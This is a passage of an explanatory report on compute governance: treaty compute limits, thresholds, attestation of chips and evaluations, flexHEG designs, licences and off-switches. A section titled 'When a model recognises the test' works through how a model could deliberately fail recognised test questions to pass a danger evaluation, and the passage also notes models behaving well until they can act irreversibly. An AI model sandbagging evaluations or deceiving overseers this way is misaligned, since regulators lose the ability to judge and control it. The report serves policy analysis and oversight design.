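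The plan depends on controlling hardware but would start without any new function in the chips. Scher and colleagues do not trust the security of current chips, so people would do the checking at first. They could also replace fast network cables with slow ones, because training needs far more communication between chips than inference does. Mechanisms built into the chips could take over later, and the chips might then no longer need to be gathered in declared sites. Where no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

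The limit has to come into force before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, the coalition would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues say would require much more invasive measures. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved since then, so that judgement needs checking again.

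### Why the treaty also restricts research

Because training methods keep improving, the limit on computation would gradually lose its effect without a limit on research as well.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outsiders commonly estimate it at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the treaty's limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a run at the limit matches a run 20 times its size after ln(20) ÷ ln(r) years. The table also shows how long it takes to match a run ten times as large as GPT-4's.

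| Efficiency gain per year | Years to match 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Years to match 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 16 times | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use the factor of 3, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 from several studies. The factors of 6 and 16 fall within that range. Aguirre cites a slower rate of 2.5 for image recognition, which may not carry over to language models. Progress also comes in sudden jumps that don't show up in averages. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

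The table counts from when GPT-4's methods were new. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so even at the slowest of these rates, a training run at the treaty's limit would have matched GPT-4 by the end of 2025. GPT-4 itself caused no catastrophe, but the same process could carry a permitted run past whatever level is dangerous.

Gains in training efficiency would also undermine the inspections. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, work that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep outside a declared site, could do that in about a week. *The Closing Window* extends the trend to the point where a single consumer graphics card is enough and limits on computation become infeasible.

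So the treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If these rules slowed the annual gain to an illustrative factor of 1.2, permitted runs would take about 16 years to become 20 times as effective.

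Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is unavoidable here. They expect enforcement to be possible because few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a quite different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

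Chips cannot help much with this part of the treaty. An operation counter can't measure how efficiently an algorithm uses the operations it counts, and a researcher can work out the key idea for a better algorithm on paper. The sceptics' objection therefore applies here in another form, because the hardware limit lasts only if people can also control knowledge. Sastry and colleagues rated knowledge as one of the hardest inputs to contain.

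### Aguirre's limits on training and running

Aguirre would limit the computation used to run models as well as to train them. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into producing a model's output, and no AI system could run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The training limit is a thousand times the treaty's. Reaching it would take more than nine months with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

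The proposed limits differ partly because they serve different goals. Aguirre wants his limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that, unless they are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent human-level AI powerful enough to do great damage. He would control such AI with licences and strict legal liability for developers. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before human-level AI, because it could automate the research that leads to superintelligence.

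A training limit doesn't stop the owner of an existing model from running it faster or running more copies of it, which the speed limit addresses. Chips could enforce both the training limit and the speed limit by working only with other chips on an approved list, and by requiring a remote authority's permission for each further batch of work. Aguirre would require such permission for connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, which he equates to roughly 1,000 H100s.

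Aguirre's accounting rule counts copies that exchange messages as one system, because they influence one another's outputs. This prevents developers from avoiding the speed limit by splitting a system into communicating copies. But his starting limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is generous. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so it could produce 50 million tokens a second under this limit. That is enough for a million cooperating copies to each write 50 tokens a second. If the model is very capable, a million such copies might amount to superintelligence. Aguirre says that regulators should adjust the limit as they learn more.

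He also expects both limits to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper. The international agency he proposes could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms. In a note, he concedes that if algorithms for the most capable systems improved as fast as those for image recognition, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long".

### A threshold that starts an investigation

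The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the treaty's limit and Aguirre's, but developers may exceed it. Those who do must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as a way to pick out models that might be dangerous so that regulators can examine them more closely.

Mistakes do much less harm under the EU's approach than under the treaty's. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the EU's threshold has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork, but society loses a harmless model that would exceed the treaty's limit. A dangerous model below the EU's threshold can also still attract attention later, while a plan to prevent extinction may not get a chance to correct its mistakes.

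The two approaches also face pressure to change their thresholds in opposite directions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators may not be able to handle that many, and Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. A limit meant to prevent dangerous models from being built would have to fall over the same period, because the same amount of computation will produce more capable models.

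Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the EU's kind of threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They describe it as one tool among many and think it misguided to ask whether thresholds for computation or for capabilities are better, since regulators can use both. Regulators can use the amount of computation to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide what to do next. This is a sensible defence of a threshold as a filter, but it does not carry over to a ban on training above a threshold, because regulators would have no model to test and would have to rely on the amount of computation alone.

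Ansari points out that governments currently rely on developers to report how much computation they use in training, and that no government has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Does less computation mean less danger?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of these numbers. In a 2024 paper that Ansari quotes, she calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. If that relationship keeps changing, regulators cannot account for better algorithms just by lowering a threshold at a steady rate.

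Some small models are evidence for her view. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. That is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins. AlphaFold is a useful scientific tool, but a model that used as little computation and helped to design viruses would be just as far below that threshold. A study by Puri, which Ansari also cites, finds that models well below the usual thresholds can pose serious risks, but that lowering the thresholds enough to include them would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business.

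This objection need not defeat the treaty, which assumes only that an AI system able to outwit humanity takes a very large training run to create, not that small models are safe. That assumption fits current methods, but nobody has shown that it will hold for future ones. It also doesn't address the risk of a terrorist using a narrow model.

Developers can also obtain a capable model without doing a large training run of their own. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computation when running it.

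Reuse includes distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs. A developer could train a large model above a legal threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays below the threshold and can do many of the same things. Aguirre's rule closes this gap by adding the computation used to train the large model to the small one's total. A strict ban closes it too, because the large model would itself be illegal. Large models that people have already downloaded could still be distilled. Under the treaty, inspectors could reject distillation runs above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs would need no approval. A run below that limit could train a model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (6 × 3 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 = 9 × 10^21 FLOP).

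Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used for the original training, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. For DeepSeek-V3, 1 per cent would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would allow fine-tuning on that scale with the inspectors' approval. The cheap attack that removes a model's safety training uses far too little computation for any such limit to prevent it.

Inference is the most serious of the four gaps. Models can now often improve their answers by reasoning at length first, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it by using more computation on each answer.

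By a rough calculation, having a model make thousands of attempts at a problem would add very little to the computation counted under a training limit. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each use about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP. One chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second could do this in 22 minutes. The total is about one three-millionth of the computation used to train the model.

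Extra computation at inference can make up for less training only to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes one case where results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in inference computation, but argues that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Getting past such a plateau takes a lot of research, which the treaty would restrict. Regulators could also set a second, lower training threshold for some systems. A threshold that included inference would be harder to apply, because whether a model exceeded it would depend on how each customer used it. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing legal threshold imposes a duty on inference.

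Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the growing importance of inference may be an early sign that AI progress is starting to depend less on large training runs. They think their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

The treaty's inspectors would look for large groups of chips in one place. The low-communication methods that Kryś and colleagues describe make such groups less necessary, because each site can work alone for a while before sharing its results. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, for example, shared results only once every 38 minutes.

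The largest runs of this kind in Ansari's April 2026 survey produced models with 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is only 6 per cent of the treaty's limit but six times the amount at which inspectors would have to approve the run. Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest centralised runs.

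*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models how efficient distributed training could be and what might prevent people from using it to evade the rules. It recommends making owners register any cluster above a certain speed or memory size. Memory matters because, in the simplest form of distributed training, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. The treaty has a similar rule. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a site below the limit could hold a model with at most about 80 billion weights. More elaborate methods split the model between sites, but the sites then have to communicate much more often.

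The treaty would also count chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. This would make it illegal to secretly combine chips at different sites, but it wouldn't make the practice easier to detect. The most useful tools against it are tracking chips, auditing accounts and rewarding people who report violations.

How well these tools work depends on where the limit is set. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and slow connections cause no losses, reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year takes about 80 chips, which could be split across five sites of 16. A small, disciplined organisation might keep that secret. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 8,000 chips across 500 such sites, and a single disgruntled technician could reveal the operation.

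## Proving what a chip has computed

A limit on training compute doesn't measure what the finished model can do, so governments could instead have experts test each model. Developers could use signed statements from their chips to show that the test was run on the right model and produced the reported result. Similar statements could replace developers' own figures for the computation and data used to train a model.

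### From a secret key to a signed report

An attestation depends on four steps.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key permanently in each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys. Anyone can use a public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. Rollback protection also rejects old versions, whose weaknesses attackers may know.
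3. The firmware computes a hash of the software before starting it. This step blocks nothing and only records what the machine loaded.
4. On request, the chip signs a report containing these hashes and, as in a location check, a random number chosen by whoever asked for it.

The person who asked can then compare the hashes with those of programs they trust. A match shows which program is running, but not that the program does its job. To check that, someone has to read its source code and rebuild it to confirm that it gives the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for testing AI models under attestation, therefore requires the system's software and build instructions to be public. If researchers later find a weakness in one version, people can stop accepting reports that contain its hash.

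This kind of proof also depends on the company that issues the keys, since it could give a valid key to a device that signs false reports. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype relies on Amazon. They suggest repeating each test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. However, the model and the test questions would then be on all of these systems, and a single insecure system could leak them.

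### Keeping the owner out

A report on which program started would mean little if the machine's owner could alter the program afterward. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by isolating an area of the processor and shielding its code and data from the owner and the operating system. The processor encrypts whatever the area keeps in memory. Early versions had too little memory for most AI work. Newer ones from Intel, AMD and Amazon can hold a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia offers a version on the H100.

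Large training runs are harder to protect because thousands of chips have to exchange data all the time. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked only within a single server. Two months later, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that there was no support for using several graphics chips together. Even a full server of eight H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need

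10^24 ÷ (8 × 4 × 10^14) = 3.1 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten years, to reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of these chips. In 2025, then, it was feasible to attest a test of a model that fitted on one chip, but not the training of a leading model. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would protect work on several chips.

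The extra computation for encryption should not be the main obstacle. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. Protecting all of that traffic would take about 6.8 × 10^13 operations per second (900 × 10^9 × 75), roughly 3 per cent of the chip's capacity.

A trusted execution environment is also optional, because the developer can run other software on the same chip without it. The reports therefore show what the developer ran inside the environment, but not that the developer ran nothing else.

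### Checking a training run afterwards

Petrie and Aarne outline a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 for checking a training run after it has finished. At random moments during training, the hardware takes a snapshot of its memory, including the current weights, and stores the snapshot's hash securely. The developer keeps the snapshots and, during an audit, hands them over with the code and data. The auditor uses the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the snapshots, then picks an interval between two of them. Starting from the first, the auditor runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether this leads to the second.

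The auditor can rerun a random sample of the training run instead of the whole thing. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 20 of them, rerunning 100 at random takes a tenth of the original computation and has about a 12 per cent chance of missing all 20. If the developer has lied about only one interval, the chance of missing it is 90 per cent. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a large hidden training job but can easily miss a brief one, such as the fine-tuning attack that Gomes describes.

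Even if the developer is honest, a rerun may not match the original training exactly. Chips round their results, and chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same training can produce slightly different weights with a completely different hash. The auditor would have to compare the weights instead of their hashes and allow a margin of error, in which a dishonest developer might hide something. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that exact repetition might be possible but difficult. They also point out that the hardware feature for taking the snapshots does not exist yet.

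Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on ways to record AI training using existing hardware. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processors sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded later. This makes the record hard to fake, but an auditor still has to read the developer's code and data to judge whether the training followed the rules. A developer might allow its own government to do this, but probably not a foreign rival.

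### Inside a flexHEG

A flexHEG is meant to do the auditor's work inside the machine and release only the conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. Ideally, its design is public. The secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys the device needs to sign anything, and it could also destroy the AI chip.

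The guarantee processor needs information that the chip's owner cannot falsify. Petrie and Aarne therefore want to place it on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, a position they call an interlock. The processor could then also follow data between chips, which matters because a single chip in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and the purpose becomes clearer only from how the chips work together.

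The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with the network card, which sits on the slowest of these paths. Modern network cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and companies other than the AI chip's manufacturer can supply the cards. But data moving only between chips in the same server would not pass through the card. The card would have to monitor that data by reading the chips' memory, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

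The developer's software could declare every operation, for example "multiply these two blocks of memory and store the result here". The guarantee processor would then check the computation by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to repeat roughly half a per cent of the work.

The declarations from a large cluster would soon become unmanageable. If each chip produced 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second. The devices would have to summarise the record as they went, and each kind of rule might need a different summary.

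Petrie and Aarne have worked out a method for counting operations across devices. Each device keeps a log of all the devices that have contributed to its data and how many operations each has performed. It sends this log with its results, and the receiving device adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher figure where a device appears in both. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million devices would take only about 30 megabytes.

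A developer could still try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. One defence is to accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected the data or somebody registered its hash at least three months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the nine waits between them would take 27 months.

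The rules have to be updatable because AI methods change. A flexHEG could require signatures from more governments for a new program than for a small change to a number. An update could also change who has to approve later updates.

A device of this kind could support several sorts of claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Training this model took less than 10^24 FLOP" | Combined operation logs | Whether some of the computation entered disguised as ordinary data |
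| "The developer trained it only on these datasets" | Hashes of all the data used | What the datasets contain |
| "This model passed this evaluation" | Hashes of the weights and the evaluation, with the score | Whether the evaluation measures the danger |
| "These chips trained no other large model" | Records that account for the chips' whole capacity | What chips outside the system did |

The last claim is hard to prove because the developer has to account for all of the chips' time, including when they were idle. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, can do about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If the developer's records account for 90 per cent of that, the remaining 10^23 FLOP could have been used for a secret training run ten times as large as the treaty would allow without approval.

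Petrie and colleagues also hope to verify training techniques, such as whether a developer used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. They admit that knowing this alone would not be very useful today, because researchers do not yet understand well enough how a model's safety depends on its training. Better hardware would not provide that understanding.

### What researchers have built

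The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an AI chip's power use at high resolution, which is only a small part of the design. Attested evaluations have come further, but still on a small scale.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's servers. The environment ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and had little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

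The system worked but produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A test with 500 questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take about three days instead of 41 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues say in their summary that the system costs 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip, but this figure leaves out the cost of the protected environment. By their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip. They expect that a version for graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce this to about five times.

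### One rule, step by step

Suppose a rule allows weights with hash H to be deployed only if they score below T on evaluation E, where E is 500 questions about making a dangerous virus and T is 20 per cent. A high score means that the model contains too much dangerous information. With Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the rule could work as follows.

1. A regulator and an independent evaluator agree on E. They keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to fail them.
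2. A trusted execution environment starts from publicly available software, creates a new pair of keys and signs a report that includes the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the report. They then encrypt the weights and the questions so that only this environment can decrypt them.
4. The environment computes the hashes of the weights and of E, runs the evaluation, and publishes a signed statement that H scored 12 per cent on E.
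5. When somebody wants to deploy the weights, the chip computes their hash and looks for a signed statement about H. It runs the weights only if the score is below 20 per cent.

In Schnabl and colleagues' version of the last step, the environment rejects weights whose hash doesn't match that of the tested model, and users receive signed evidence that their answers come from that model. A flexHEG could apply this rule to every model on the chip, whether or not the developer wanted to take part.

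If the hardware is secure, the statement proves that this evaluation ran on these weights and produced a score of 12 per cent. The developer cannot submit a weaker model for testing, change the questions or report a false score. The developer also doesn't have to show anyone the weights. The evaluator might try to smuggle them out through the test program, but the program can release only a score. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it carries about nine bits of information, while the compressed weights of the Llama model take up 32 billion bits.

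The statement does not prove that a model scoring 12 per cent is safe. The questions may test textbook knowledge when the danger is practical help in a laboratory, and the regulator may have set the limit at the wrong level. E also contains no questions about the model's goals, so the score does not measure them.

Random variation could also undermine the rule. In three set-ups, the compressed Llama model answered 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly, a difference Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the random choice of words. A developer whose model is slightly too capable could repeat the evaluation until it passes. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of falling below the limit, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the environment to publish every result and judging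 the model by the highest.

A model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use. A model that knows little about viruses may become much more helpful once it can search the internet. Harack and colleagues note that their verification scheme cannot by itself cover computations that use outside tools. A signed statement about the weights has the same limitation unless evaluators test the model with the tools it will have in use.

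### When a model recognises the test

The most serious weakness is that a model may recognise the test and change its behaviour, as AISI saw in a few cases. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 per cent of the 500 questions in E, but it recognises 400 of them as test questions and deliberately gets those wrong. It answers 60 of the other 100 correctly, so it scores 12 per cent and passes, with every hash and signature correct.

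Hardware offers some protection if the developer is responsible for the deception. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to fail them. Training records could also show whether the developer taught the model to do badly in tests. Petrie and colleagues think this is plausible but hard to do without revealing the developer's secrets. They call evaluations that withstand such training "a very difficult open problem".

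A model that has learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it is harder to catch, because its training records may contain nothing suspicious. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the model recognises the style of a test rather than a particular question. The model could also recognise a test from the protected environment, which has no internet connection and starts with an empty memory. Running users' requests in the same kind of environment, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would remove that clue.

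Evaluators could also examine what a model does in real use. Petrie and colleagues describe signed records of deployed models, including evidence that automatic monitoring was switched on. If inspectors could later check a random selection of real conversations, a model could pass every inspection only by behaving well almost all the time. These checks would help against repeated, minor misconduct, but they would protect much less against a model that behaves well until it can do something irreversible, because the inspection comes afterwards.

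### Which weights count as approved?

Some proposals go further and would let chips run only approved weights. Requiring an exact match with an approved hash would block harmful fine-tuning, but it would also delay every repair until the new weights were evaluated and approved. The delay would be short if the evaluation were fully automatic. If it took experts several weeks, a developer who discovered that a model was helping criminals would have to withdraw the model or leave the faulty version in service in the meantime.

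A more flexible rule could allow certain changes approved in advance. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the protected environment can compress a model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. The developer can then have the compressed version tested but deploy the original, assuming the two behave alike.

In a test for dangerous abilities, this assumption would lead a regulator to underestimate the danger. The compressed Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge, while the uncompressed one, which could also handle longer texts, scored 58.9. With the same 7.5-point gap on the virus test, an original that scored 24 per cent would pass because its compressed version scored 16.5. A regulator should therefore test the most capable version that the developer may deploy.

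Harack and colleagues mention research on recognising whether two models are nearly identical, even if somebody has tried to disguise the similarity. Such a method could help find stolen copies, but it would be a poor basis for approving models that resemble a tested one, because an attack that removes safety training may leave a model's weights almost unchanged.

A chip also has to detect that it is running a model. Somebody could write a program that looks like a physics simulation and treats the forbidden weights as its data. Petrie and Aarne consider letting people use the chips only through a software framework with a limited set of functions. This would make some forbidden programs impossible to write, but every user, including people whose work has nothing to do with AI, would have to adapt their work to the framework.

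The rule cannot apply to every use of a model either, because training creates a new set of weights at each step and developers have to run unapproved models to test them. If "deployment" means only offering a model to customers, a developer could still give an unapproved model important work inside the company, which is one way a lawful developer could lose control.

### Promises that rivals can check

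The best argument for attested claims is that rivals could check each other's promises without exposing their secrets. Suppose the United States and China agree not to deploy any model that scores above a certain level in a test of hacking ability. If each let the other's inspectors examine its models, it would risk giving away its best technology, which Petrie and colleagues warn could make the race worse. With attestation, each side would learn only that the other's declared models had scored below the limit, and they would not need to find a third party that both trusted with their secrets.

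Arms control provides a precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles was workable partly because engineers had developed equipment that let the Americans check whether missiles leaving a Soviet factory complied. Harack and colleagues stress that this work began years before the treaty.

The best argument against relying on attested evaluations is that they have every weakness of the evaluation itself. Suppose a test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, but developers skip it or falsify the result for a third of them. The test then stops 40 per cent of dangerous models. Perfect attestation would raise this to 60 per cent, but no further. If models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, attestation would certify the other 95 per cent as safe. Officials might also trust such a result more than they should because it is signed.

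Attestation can therefore help a great deal when a government or company is cheating, but it adds almost nothing against a deceptive model until researchers have a test the model cannot fool.

### Separate hardware and a jointly trusted data centre

Harack and colleagues doubt that rival states would trust new mechanisms inside each other's AI chips. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can examine them all without destroying the chip. Even if inspectors took some chips apart, they couldn't prove that the rest were identical.

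Their plan puts new verification equipment in the data centre's network. The equipment computes hashes of all data passing between the machines, and both states receive the hashes. Later, the developer sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and guard together. Computers there check that the data match the earlier hashes, then run the other state's secret tests on them. Only the results leave the building, and the computers delete the data afterwards.

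The network equipment can be much simpler than an AI chip. Manufacturers could make it with older technology, and the two states could inspect it or produce it together. Harack and colleagues also describe a version that relies on the trusted execution environments in existing AI chips. Using both versions at once would force a cheater to defeat two independent systems.

A flexHEG could block a forbidden computation before it starts, whereas the neutral data centre in the Oxford plan detects it afterwards. But the Oxford plan leaves the chips under their owner's control and gives a foreign government no power to stop them. The two designs are more similar than they look, because a flexHEG built into a network card would monitor much of the same traffic as the Oxford equipment.

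The plan works only if the inspectors can be sure that all connections out of the developer's building pass through the equipment, which is becoming harder as transmitters get smaller. A developer could also hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of the network version. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules for data centres but could probably do so after five years of serious effort.

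For the rule about H, E and T, the neutral data centre would establish that these weights received this score, as a trusted execution environment would. It would add a dispute about the tests, because the state that owns the model would want to inspect a secret test for code that steals information, while the other state would want to hide the questions. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a secret test does what its author claims, but expect that these may never be perfect.

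Keeping hashes lets evaluators retest a model years later. If the developer has to preserve the weights, the neutral data centre can apply a better test and use the hash to confirm that it is testing the same model. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about old usage records, which inspectors could search again with improved software. The risk of being caught by methods that nobody has invented yet may deter cheating, but detection comes too late if the model has already caused a catastrophe.

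## Slowing or stopping chips that are already running

To interrupt a model that is causing harm now, someone has to be able to act on the chips while they run, not just search old records. Engineers have proposed licences that expire, off-switches scattered through the chip, and controls that slow the chip's memory. None of these requires information about the model, so they are a good test of the abstraction argument.

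### Licences that run out

Offline licensing makes a chip's permission to work temporary. The owner regularly obtains a licence, a small signed file, and passes it to the chip, which needs no internet connection of its own. Foster's planned bill would require advanced chips to have a licence. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a "throttling action" slows the chip or shuts it down when the allowance runs out.

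*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update. Its meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.

1. The chip checks that the licence has the regulator's signature and names this particular chip, and that its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
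2. It records the serial number permanently, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
3. It works normally while the meter counts down.
4. At zero, it stops until it receives another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.41 billion cycles per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100, would use that up in

10^15 ÷ (1.41 × 10^9) = 7.1 × 10^5 seconds,

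or about eight days. Petrie chose clock cycles because the scheme only has to turn chips on or off. It doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another, as Nvidia's cryptocurrency detector did.

Hardware controls can slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a design from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal computational performance. He compares it to Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells customers licences to unlock functions of processors they already own.

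A fall to 1 per cent of normal speed would cripple training, because 10,000 chips that reach 10^24 FLOP in three days would need about 290. The effect on inference depends on whether the chip limits arithmetic or memory traffic. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the 54 gigabytes of a model with 27 billion weights about 55 times a second. The arithmetic for those 55 tokens takes only 3 × 10^12 operations, less than 1 per cent of the 4 × 10^14 the chip can perform in a second. If the limit applied to arithmetic alone, an unlicensed chip could still serve one user at nearly full speed, though it could no longer serve a hundred at once. Limiting memory traffic to 1 per cent of the normal rate would be much harsher, since each token would take almost two seconds.

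### An off-switch in ten thousand pieces

In the firmware design, one piece of software controls whether the whole chip is allowed to work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading that control across the thousands of small security blocks already described as a way of metering computation. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The circuit that checks digital signatures makes up nearly all of each block.

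Each block controls a small function that the chip needs, such as directing packets of data left or right depending on their address. If the block has no allowance left, it stops performing this function and the chip's results become useless. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up, so if a thief unplugs a chip to move it, it won't work when it is plugged back in.

To get more allowance, a block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to whoever authorises the chip. The licence returned is valid only for that number. This makes it harder to stockpile licences, which Petrie had identified as a weakness of his firmware design. In that design, the regulator would have to ask for proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing new ones.

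Petrie calls the block a "deadman's switch" because the chip stops unless somebody regularly renews its licence. Keeping the chip offline or shielding it from radio signals would therefore stop it, whereas a smuggler could use either method to keep a chip running if it stopped only on receiving an "off" signal.

Like the other on-chip meters, these off-switches have no working prototype, according to Ansari.

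### Slowing the memory

Stopping a chip completely is a drastic response when there is only a suspicion, and it also stops any other work on that chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, which four researchers at Princeton University released in July 2026, instead proposes chips that would normally run AI at full speed and slow down only on command, by an amount that depends on how worried people are.

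The dial works by restricting the chip's memory. A chip's main memory is large but slow, so the chip keeps data it will soon reuse in a smaller, faster store called the L2 cache, which all its cores share. Each core also has its own small store, called shared memory because the many small tasks inside the core share it. The researchers simulated an A100 and restricted ten features of its memory and internal connections in steps, down to one-eighth of the normal level or, for delays, up to eight times the normal length. They selected the four restrictions that slowed language models most reliably with the least effect on everything else.

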